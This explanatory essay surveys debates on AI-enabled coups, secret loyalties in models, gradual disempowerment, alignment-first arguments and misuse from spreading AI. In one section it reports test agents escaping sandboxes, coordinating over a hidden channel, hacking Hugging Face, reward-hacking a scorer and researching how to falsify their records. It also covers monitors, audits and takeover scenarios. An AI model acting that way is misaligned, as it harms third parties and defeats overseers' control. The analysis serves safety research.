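# Objections to constraining AI leaders for the sake of distributed power

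## Who the AI leaders are and what would constrain them

A small number of companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a few people inside each company decide what the systems are for, who may use them and when the public gets to see them. AI leaders are the heads of these companies, their senior staff, and the government officials who direct the most advanced projects. Some researchers fear that a few of these leaders could use AI to gain large and unchecked power over everyone else, which is known as power concentration. These researchers want limits on what leaders can do with their own systems, and many also want to spread AI capability more widely. Their critics reply that such measures would distract from worse dangers, help terrorists and rival states, hand power to regulators, or guard against something that will never happen.

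*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) already argued that a small group using AI to gain power over the rest of humanity was a likelier threat than the war between humans and machines that Hollywood depicts. In April 2025, the research organization Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, which makes the argument much more fully. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power, by one person or a small group, that advanced AI makes possible. The paper is about AI that outperforms top human experts at things like weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and it says the systems of early 2025 fell far short of that. It makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In the scenarios it presents as most plausible, whoever eventually seizes power starts out with much more modest aims.

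### Human takeover and AI takeover

Most people could lose control of their future in two ways. In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control of a country or the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems very rapid AI progress would bring, lists both among its "grand challenges".

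Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals people intend, which leaves open whose goals those are. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, deliberately defined it narrowly in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, where an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he called this property intent alignment. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, because it only has to try. The definition also places no condition on the operator, so a system perfectly intent-aligned with an aspiring dictator would do its best to make him one.

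A full solution to intent alignment would therefore remove much of the danger of AI takeover, but human takeover would remain possible and might become easier. Davidson and colleagues consider three cases. If leaders can align AI, they can align it to themselves. If they have failed to align it and don't know it, they may attempt a coup with systems that only pretend to obey, and those systems may later seize power for themselves. Only obvious misalignment lowers the risk of a coup, since few people would attempt one with AI systems they could see were unreliable.

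### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs people to carry the rifles, collect the taxes and keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. Soldiers have often refused to join coups, and employees have exposed wrongdoing at their own companies. In 1973 the American attorney general resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate.

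*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of what citizens now take for granted rests on the same dependence. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Citizens have visible control over a government through elections, and less visible control through its need for their labour, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need may matter more than elections, though it is hard to tell because no one has ever seen a state without it.

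AI could be the first example. Davidson and colleagues estimate how much labour a single company might command. They use a projection from the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company could have computing power of about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between one million AI workers (10^23 ÷ 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 ÷ 10^13). Each would work 8,760 hours a year, against about 1,800 for an American employee, so even the low estimate would do the work of about five million people. For comparison, the world employs the equivalent of roughly 20 million full-time researchers.

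The estimate is loose, with a range that spans a factor of ten thousand, and it assumes an AI that matches human experts. A large headcount also doesn't threaten a government by itself. Most routes to a coup require AI to be doing the work of soldiers and officials, which would take better robots, better software, and an institution willing to deploy them.

### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues see three ways this labour could make coups easier: leaders could have AI workforces loyal to them alone, hide such loyalties inside systems that appear to serve everyone, or keep the strongest capabilities to themselves.

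One of the report's short fictional scenarios involves robots that are openly loyal to one leader. A state in a tense stand-off with a rival hurries to replace human soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. This can happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. The ambiguity is also hard to remove, because leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is.

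An AI system has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately built into it a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI project is the person most likely to do this, especially if he has replaced most of the staff with AI. He could instruct the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor, and eventually the army would install a descendant in its weapons. Such a system would work flexibly for its master, as a human spy does, whereas a system with a backdoor misbehaves in a preset way when it meets a rare trigger.

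In 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that it would be hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system unnoticed, because the work would take many skilled people. Automating AI research would remove that obstacle. Detection might improve too, although outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they are auditing and no access to its training data. The lack of training data looks like a serious handicap, because *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only query a model mostly missed loyalties planted in it, while checks of the training data reliably found the planted samples.

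Exclusive access can belong to one project or to some of the people within it. One project may end up with it because rising costs drive competitors out, a government merges the projects, or one company automates AI research first and pulls ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why even a small lead could matter. Suppose two companies follow the same growth curve, one six months ahead of the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as the follower indefinitely. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the six-month lead covers more and more doublings, so the ratio keeps growing.

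Inside a project, the problem is who gets to use the newest system. Companies generally use their models in-house before any release, which is called internal deployment, and an executive could cite security or productivity as a reason to limit the best model to a few people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how to govern internal deployment, describes a similar scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next-generation system, nobody checks what they do with it, and they begin to use it to consolidate their power.

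Another scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* shows how exclusive access could end in a coup. A government merges AI development into a single project on national-security grounds, and the president and a few officials keep the best hacking capabilities for themselves. Meanwhile, the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes him, the president hacks many of the military systems at once, disables some, and uses the others to impose martial law. The hack works because the project's AI designed most of these systems and reused the same flawed software in them.

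The other scenario can start without military AI. A company automates its research, then replaces all its employees, and builds factories and general-purpose robots with the trillions of dollars it takes in. The government moves to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive orders the robots to manufacture tiny drones, uses them against key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state. Raising a private army today would take thousands of people several years, and someone would reveal the plan, but in this scenario robots replace those people.

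Both scenarios depend on no rival catching up in time, and the second also depends on a government letting a company build an enormous robot industry before it acts. But a plotter may not need to defeat a whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions because other units stayed out. Few of these coups happened in stable democracies, and people disagree about how much AI would change that.

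### Slower routes

Most people could also lose power without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) assume that governments and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can threaten those institutions' hold on power. Once AI does the work more cheaply, the money no longer depends on people. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse.

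The model is the "resource curse" of rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals. They have less need to tax their citizens, so they earn nothing extra from better schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, since an oil state still needs some workers and officials and has to plan for when its oil runs out. They suggest that one warning sign would be a rich country's budget coming to depend on AI companies as heavily as some states depend on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, whereas corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries (a club of mostly rich democracies) in 2022.

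Drago and Laine's own cases show that the resource curse is avoidable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Norway put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine answer that Norway was a well-run democracy before it found oil, and that Oman's rulers spent money on the population because they feared revolt, which AI surveillance and autonomous drones could give them less reason to fear. That is a reasonable reply about autocracies. For established democracies, the comparison supports a weaker claim, that AI income would remove one of the government's reasons to serve citizens and votes would have to provide more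 of the incentive.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, which requires no malicious actor and may leave no human in charge. Companies that keep humans involved in decisions lose to companies that don't, so decisions about hiring and investment pass to AI. States face the same pressure from rival states. As AI takes over policing, administration and the drafting of laws, officials lose the chance to use their discretion, and citizens can no longer put pressure on the state by withholding cooperation. Elections may continue even as ministers rely on AI to tell them what the law is and what to change in it.

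Kulveit and colleagues argue that using politics to correct the economy can make things worse. If the state supports citizens whom AI has put out of work, they come to depend on its payments and it no longer needs their taxes. The state then gains leverage over the people who were supposed to control it.

These slower arguments depend less on sudden events than a coup scenario does, but they require more of everything else to stay on track. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress while human influence declines. A society whose institutions were failing might be unable to keep its chip factories running. Economists have also taken up the subject cautiously. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the possibility that human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks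 democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an improbable but very bad outcome. He allows that AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### The proposed measures

Davidson and colleagues sort their remedies into rules, technical means of enforcing the rules, and ways of empowering more people to intervene. For judging the objections, it is more useful to separate internal constraints, which limit what leaders can do with AI inside their own project or government, from diffusion measures, which spread AI capability to more developers, states or users. The spread of dangerous capabilities is usually called proliferation.

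| Kind | Measure | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Internal constraint | Rules of use | Published specifications of how a model should behave, and government contracts, forbid help with coups and bar officials from using state AI for party advantage |
| Internal constraint | AI that follows the law | Developers train systems, military ones above all, to refuse illegal orders |
| Internal constraint | Audits for secret loyalties | Independent auditors examine a model's internals, its training data and the code that trained it |
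| Internal constraint | Logging and review | The project records who uses its AI, for what and with how much computing power, and several people check the records |
| Internal constraint | Security against insiders | Separate teams control separate stages of development, and risky steps need several signatures, including for executives |
| Internal constraint | Split military command | No single person can direct enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup |
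| Internal constraint | Whistleblower protection | Staff have a secure way to report abuses, and the law forbids retaliation |
| Internal constraint | Government oversight | Officials and legislators from all major parties learn what the systems can do, and regulators can block dangerous steps |
| Diffusion measure | Several competing projects | Governments avoid centralization, which means reducing the number of leading projects, at the limit to one |
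| Diffusion measure | Shared access | Auditors, legislators, allied governments and, where it is safe, the public can use the strongest systems |
| Diffusion measure | Open weights | A developer publishes a model's trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it |

Many of the objections apply only to the diffusion measures. More developers may mean more racing, and more users may mean more misuse, but logging what a chief executive asks the company's AI to do does not help terrorists get weapons. Protecting whistleblowers does not help a rival state catch up either, unless their disclosures are careless. Someone can therefore reject open weights and still want auditors to look for secret loyalties. Internal constraints do have drawbacks, since they slow researchers down and oversight gives more people information that a spy would want. These drawbacks raise questions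 about how much burden to accept and how to design the constraints.

Shared access falls partly under both kinds, because an auditor cannot judge a system without using it. Davidson and colleagues recommend different access for each capability. Several government bodies would oversee the development of military capabilities, which would not be widely shared. Hacking capabilities would go first to the people who defend critical systems. AI research capabilities would go to employees and auditors, so that no executive could give an AI a hidden loyalty too sophisticated for anyone else to detect. Strategic advice would be available to almost everyone. Davidson and colleagues reject outright any arrangement in which only one actor holds a dangerous capability, though they accept that centralization could reduce some other risks. Their recommendations do not include open weights, so objections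 to open release do not apply to most of what they propose.

Proposals for dealing with the slower routes to concentrated power rely more on diffusion, because an audit can catch a plotter, but a government can stop needing its taxpayers without anyone plotting. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine call for better institutions but argue that these won't hold on their own once the incentives have changed, so they also want decentralized technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. The case for diffusion is weaker in Kulveit and colleagues' account, where AI is already spreading and competition is what pushes humans out, so more competing projects could speed up the process. They suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic procedures, but concede that no one has a concrete and plausible plan.

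Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove internal constraints. They point out, however, that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that removing oversight would harm other powerful people, who could resist. They also suggest that many potential usurpers may be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but would not work to overcome a series of safeguards. This seems their best reply, since the safeguards would only need to be a nuisance. Finally, they hope that leaders will accept limits because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power, but this reasoning is less persuasive to someone who already runs the leading project.

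### The camps that object

Most of the opposition comes from three camps that agree on little else. Accelerationists want AI to advance and spread as fast as possible, and they distrust safety rules because they think these invite regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. The national-security camp holds that a country facing a determined rival needs secrecy and strong central authority over its most powerful technology, and cannot risk constraining its leaders or giving away its lead. The alignment-first camp thinks AI takeover is the greater danger, so talent and political effort should go to alignment before anyone worries about which humans end up in control. Its views overlap with what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the extinction doctrine, whose adherents believe that AI far beyond human ability is possible, that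 it may well come soon, and that automated AI research will speed its arrival.

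## The objection that alignment must come first

Nearly everyone in the alignment-first camp accepts that a dictator with a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly all mental work, would be dangerous, but they doubt that he could get one to serve him. Developers train their systems towards the behaviour they want, but they cannot yet give a system a chosen set of values and verify that it has them. If that is still so when someone builds a superintelligence, they argue, it will pursue goals that nobody picked. Everyone, including its builder, will lose power and probably die. On this view, developers must learn how to make a superintelligence serve anyone before the question of whom it should serve arises.

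### Why obedience is hard to build

In April 2026, Joe Rogero published the dialogue *A conversation on concentration of power*. Rogero works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless people stop it. One speaker in the dialogue fears that a few technologists will build a superintelligence and use it to rule the world forever. The other thinks this is possible but very unlikely, and defends his view by working out what such an AI would have to be like. Their example is an AI that Elon Musk builds to do whatever he wants.

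Suppose the AI follows orders to the letter, and its owner tells it to make Mars habitable. The job needs an enormous amount of material, and the Earth is a nearby source. The owner can add that the AI must leave people enough to live comfortably, but then the AI has to decide how much is enough. However many conditions the owner adds, the AI will still have to judge some things for itself.

So the owner needs an AI that acts on what he means. For example, it has to know whether he would let it clear all of California's redwoods, or half of them, to make room for solar panels and factories. Many people would object, some perhaps with military force, and he may or may not want the AI to wait for permits. It could ask him every such question, which would slow it down enormously, or it could predict his answers. A superintelligence would predict many of them easily. But he has never thought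 about most of these choices, and some results would horrify him only once he saw them, so the AI needs an extremely accurate model of him.

Rogero next argues that there is no single consistent person to model. The owner would give opposite answers to the same question in different contexts. His values have changed over the years, and the AI has to choose which version of him to follow. He may get drunk, order the AI to hurry up and forget the redwoods, and hate himself in the morning. An AI that obeys him in every state of mind also has a reason to nudge him towards states in which his demands are easy to meet. A superintelligence could do that just by talking to him, which would leave him in charge in name only.

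To avoid this, the AI would have to care about what its owner would endorse on reflection, including the kind of person he would want to become. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, long ago proposed a similar goal for AI called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky meant it to cover all of humanity, whereas the would-be ruler needs it for one man. Rogero concludes that anyone who could build such an AI would have more or less solved alignment. If someone came close but failed, everyone would probably die, including him.

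Rogero concedes that AI is already becoming a tool of surveillance and censorship, and he limits his argument to the scenario of permanent rule by superintelligence. He also grants that a full solution to alignment might let its owner impose his own values on everyone. Even then, he thinks an average person's considered wishes might produce a tolerable world, because most people care about others, who care about others in turn, though a monster's wishes would not. He still concludes that alignment is far more pressing, and he expects that governance, transparency and the science gained from solving alignment would make the problem of power manageable.

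Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares go further. The "anyone" in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, means that a careful democracy and a reckless tyrant would get the same result. A footnote that came up in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives their view that people at their present level of ability should not attempt technical alignment at all. They would have humanity find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result, so their programme isn't quite "alignment first". Enhancement could take a long time, and the world would have to stop building powerful AI before it began.

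### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 supports the premise of this argument, at least for the systems of that month. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The tests used AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction, and each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around these restrictions, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no human had directed them to.

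OpenAI invited outsiders to look at the records. They came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

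METR judges that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel came from those 198. The agents had found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

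The agents were pursuing a test score by means their developer had not intended, which researchers call reward hacking. That is far from plotting to rule. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. Still, the company had built a system for one task, hundreds of copies did something else, and the company took about a week to notice the break-in. This is roughly what the alignment-first camp says developers should expect.

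OpenAI had more control available than it was using. The main model was for research only and ran with reduced safeguards. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent set up the main channel that the others joined. At that scale, even a hundredfold reduction may leave enough misbehaving agents to cause trouble.

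The incident's implications for later systems are harder to judge. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models and weaken the security meant to catch it. As AI did more of the company's work, the operation could end up controlling the company.

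Cotra's forecast depends on the agents' goals changing as well as their skills. The July agents made little effort to hide from people. They researched ways to falsify their own records, but they did so to fool the scorer. Cotra thinks they could easily have used the same methods against human investigators. That may be true, but METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. One reader of Cotra's post suggested a plainer description, in which a system tries very hard to finish its task and finds that secrecy and cooperation help. That description is less sinister, but it would still be worrying if later systems tried equally hard at larger tasks.

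### Would a badly aimed AI stop a dictator?

Rogero counts a ruler as successful only if the AI gives him a world that he would still endorse after long reflection, and almost everyone who tried would plausibly fail by that standard. A coup requires only systems that follow limited orders, such as disabling a radar network or guarding a building, for a few days or weeks. Armies have carried out many coups without a faithful model of their generals' considered values. The new ruler would still control the country even if the AI misjudged what he would have wanted done with the redwoods.

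The alignment-first camp can answer that a very strong system pursues the wrong target much more effectively, so errors that people would survive in a weak system become fatal in a strong one. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how capable the AI is. AI might be good enough for a coup, or for lasting repression, well before slightly wrong goals would kill everyone, and until then its mistakes might cause the ruler only minor problems. Software that reads every message, cameras that recognize every face and weapons that need no soldiers all seem to require less than superintelligence.

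Much of the disagreement depends on how long that period would last. If automated AI research moves systems from the lower level to the higher one within months, few plotters will have time to act. Any who did would also have to stop developing more capable AI, since the next generation might depose them. If the transition takes ten years, a regime could be well established before anyone builds a superintelligence.

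The alignment-first camp may also doubt that the kind of AI a plotter most wants will exist during the period. Rogero titled an October 2025 post *We won't get docile, brilliant AIs before we solve alignment*. If he is right, this is a problem for the scenarios of Davidson and colleagues, which assume AI that outperforms top human experts and still obeys. It is much less of a problem for a government that already holds power and wants to keep it, because such a government can manage with obedient, mediocre AI and use police officers for the work the AI can't do.

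The July agents illustrate both sides of this. A plotter could not have relied on such agents to take orders only from him. In one case, an agent had doubts about an unauthorized action but went ahead after another agent posted an approval. A few agents refused to take part, as some soldiers refuse to join a coup, but hundreds of others carried on without them and the attack succeeded. A plotter who wanted only disruption, and did not much mind other damage, might accept agents this unruly.

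A would-be ruler may also try to seize power even if he is bound to fail, since, as Davidson and colleagues point out, he may not know that his AI is only pretending to obey. Even a ruler whose AI is obedient may gradually hand it so much of the work of staying in power that he can no longer take it back. In both cases the alignment-first camp would be right that AI ends up in control, but people would have lived under a human dictator first.

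### Whether work on power can wait

Suppose researchers solve alignment first, but only intent alignment, which makes a system do whatever its operator wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between transition risks, which come from moving from one condition to another, and state risks, which last as long as a condition does. Misalignment is mostly a transition risk, because the danger is high while people are learning to build aligned systems and close to zero once they know how and do it. An obedient superintelligence creates a state risk, because even if its first operator is decent, power may change him, and someone else will eventually take over.

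Laws could restrict who may use the system and for what, but the AI itself would not resist an operator who ignored them. Other people would have to stop him while a superintelligence helped him against them. Solving alignment first would therefore mean starting on the problem of power when it was already at its worst.

Some people conclude that alignment work itself does harm. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, holds that the fundamental danger is the raw power that a superintelligence would confer, whether or not the system goes rogue. He thinks that much alignment work, however well meant, brings catastrophic capabilities closer. For example, it could attract investment by making AI better at doing what customers ask, and so easier to sell. But holding back alignment work looks like a poor remedy for power concentration. If developers still build a superintelligence and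 nobody can control it, power will be concentrated in the AI.

A better response is for developers to align AI to the law, or to values that citizens settle democratically, so that it refuses an operator who goes against them. Someone who already had an intent-aligned superintelligence would lose enormous power if the public replaced it with one that served everybody, and he would have the means to prevent that. "Alignment first" doesn't specify which kind of alignment should come first, and achieving the wrong kind may prevent the other. Nobody has a reliable method for either. Rogero suspects that an AI might be easier to aim at everyone than at one person, because the developer would not have to define exactly who that person is, including when he is asleep or drunk.

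Timing is another reason to start now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows that an aligned superintelligence could solve some problems for us, but argues that certain solutions are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up. Its examples are agreements to share power once human-level AI exists and improvements to slow-moving institutions. Leaders are also easier to constrain while they still need other people. Today a chief executive depends on his engineers, his investors and the government, all of whom can ask for something in return for their support, and he cannot be sure that his company will win. Once he has automated the engineers' work and pulled far ahead, he has much less reason to accept constraints.

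Effort is still limited, and the objection is most persuasive as a claim about how to allocate it. Suppose one person puts the chance that a superintelligence would obey anybody at 5%, and another puts it at 50% (both numbers are illustrative). Work that is useful only if the superintelligence obeys is worth ten times as much to the second person. MIRI's priorities make sense given its pessimism. But the calculation leaves out work on weaker AI, where much of the danger from human rulers lies, and it treats alignment and constraining leaders as more separate than they are.

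OpenAI's response to the July incident shows the overlap. One of its teams had noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access, as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Afterwards OpenAI began to require monitoring of reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. It also wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. OpenAI made these changes to catch misaligned AI, but a record of what AI does inside the company could also expose an executive who was misusing it, if he could not edit the record and someone outside his control read it. Most of the additional work is arranging that independence, which requires lawyers and auditors more than alignment researchers. Political attention is harder to share,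 and a legislature that will pass only one serious AI law may have to choose between aligning AI and constraining the people who lead it.

### Stopping before superintelligence

Halting the development of superintelligence would seem to answer both worries, since nobody can lose control of a system that hasn't been built, or use it to rule. Yudkowsky and Soares see a halt as a way to buy time to enhance human intelligence. People who worry mainly about concentrated power can favour a halt until there is an accepted way to use a superintelligence well. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, covers the practical means: tracking chips, setting thresholds for training, inspecting facilities, and reaching an agreement between the United States and China. It also covers whom to trust with a superintelligence if someone did solve alignment, so at least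 some discussion of a halt includes the problem of power.

How much a halt would limit the concentration of power depends on where governments draw the line. If they banned only superintelligence, they would keep the AI needed for surveillance and policing, and companies could go on building systems just under the limit. A ban that also covered less capable systems would prevent more abuse, but it would be harder to define, because much of the research that leads towards superintelligence also improves ordinary products, and harder to enforce without intrusive inspection. A democracy that stopped on its own might lose influence over countries that carried on. Whoever enforced a worldwide halt would hold a great deal of power.

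A single company can stop, at least briefly. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security, and it reports that the work came at significant cost and delayed its research. But that pause was in the company's own interest and had a foreseeable end. The halt Yudkowsky and Soares propose would require every developer in the world to stop, possibly for decades, and to believe that the others had stopped too.

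During the halt, AI leaders would keep their existing models, chips and money. Legislators and courts would have time to write and test rules for these leaders, time they will not have if progress is fast, but the delay would help only if they used it. Someone would also have to decide when to end the halt, and the leaders who could restart their projects soonest would have the most to gain from that decision.

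## The objection that spreading AI capability increases misuse

Many people who distrust AI leaders want far more people to have powerful AI, so that nobody can dominate everybody else. The objection is that a few of those people will want to commit mass murder, and an AI that does whatever its operator wants will help them do it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

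Bostrom's main illustration is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult and expensive to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the imaginary history, governments might close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the method would leak, or somebody would rediscover it. Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, whether from hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

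Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

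A weapon can create this kind of vulnerability by being extremely easy to use or extremely destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" covers dangers from powerful states as well as from ordinary people. It describes a world in which a few such states can devastate civilization and have a strong incentive to do so, for example because whoever strikes first wins. Keeping AI away from the public would not reduce that danger, so the hypothesis doesn't by itself favour leaving AI with governments.

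### How obedient AI could spread until someone uses it

Bostrom's argument is about technology in general. Nielsen argues that AI could quickly uncover dangerous technologies that people might otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found. It could also supply skill to people who so far have had only the motive. Most people who have wanted to end the world have not been very competent. A partial exception was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists. It ran chemical and biological weapons programmes in the 1990s, but its attacks killed dozens of people rather than millions.

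Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that widely held AI would also be unstable (ASI means artificial superintelligence). He set out the core of this argument in 2024. He expects the first human-level AIs to follow instructions, because obedience is easier to build than good values and because the people in charge will like being obeyed. Those people could try to stop anyone else from building such an AI, but this would take sabotage followed by constant monitoring and could start a nuclear war, so they may never try. He argues that more people would then get AIs that can improve themselves and invent new weapons, and that eventually someone would tell one to hide, grow stronger and take over.

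Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do. This one has many players and only one round, since the first to attack may win everything. Even someone who has the capability but no wish to rule then has a reason to attack before somebody worse does.

If the tenth holder could defeat everyone by surprise, the first holder could presumably have used similar methods to stop the other nine from getting AI at all. If the first holder wasn't strong enough for that, it is unclear why the tenth would be. Perhaps the first holder could have done it, but only with so much bloodshed that decent leaders kept putting it off until a ruthless one acted. The argument would then hold, but the outcome would depend on who the holders are as well as how many there are.

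Herd also limits his claim to future AI that can create superweapons or quickly build better AI. He thinks today's open-weight models probably make the world safer, and the next generation might too. He would prefer wide distribution until AI poses an existential threat, which leaves the problem of recognizing that point before somebody publishes a model beyond it. After that point, he wants as few holders as possible, partly because he expects most rulers with secure power would treat people well.

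### What the number of holders does to the risk

In a simple model, the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of people or organizations that have an AI capable of causing one. Suppose there are N of them, and each has the same small chance, p, of using its AI that way in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows this yearly risk for an illustrative p of one in a million.

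| Holders | Defenders stop no attempts | Defenders stop 99% | Defenders stop 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% | 9.5% |

With no defence, the world could expect one catastrophe in a thousand years if there were a thousand holders, and one every year if there were a million. Stopping 99% of attempts would reduce the yearly risk from a million holders to 1%, which adds up to about 39% over fifty years. The bottom row applies if the AI can run on ordinary laptops.

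The figure of one in a million has some basis in Bostrom, who thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment could deter. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. But he is counting people, while the model uses a chance of misuse per holder per year. The model's rate could be too high, because someone with the motive might never act, or might try once and fail. It could also be too low if the holders are organizations, since any employee with access might misuse the AI.

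It is also doubtful that holders would act independently. Bostrom notes that after one such attack, the idea would be on everyone's mind. Suppose that the million holders are harmless in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, during a war or a panic, each has a one-in-100,000 chance of attacking. The average chance is still one in a million, yet the yearly risk of at least one attack falls from 63% to about 10%, because the attacks are concentrated in the bad year, which would have about ten of them. This clustering is better if a single attack would end civilization anyway, and worse if civilization could survive one attack but not ten, or if ten at once would overwhelm defenders who could have handled them separately.

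The interception rate is even harder to estimate, because attackers choose their methods. A defence that stops 99 methods out of 100 will fail against everyone who uses the hundredth, and a capable AI could tell every attacker which method that is. A police force's past success rate may therefore be a poor guide to the share of future attacks it will stop.

Modest restrictions might achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would destroy civilization if they could, would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether the next such weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could range over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of potential attackers reduces it by less than a third of one order of magnitude.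 By the same reasoning, halving the number of people who hold AI would reduce the risk only slightly, while cutting it from a million to a thousand could reduce the risk a great deal.

### Whether defence can keep up

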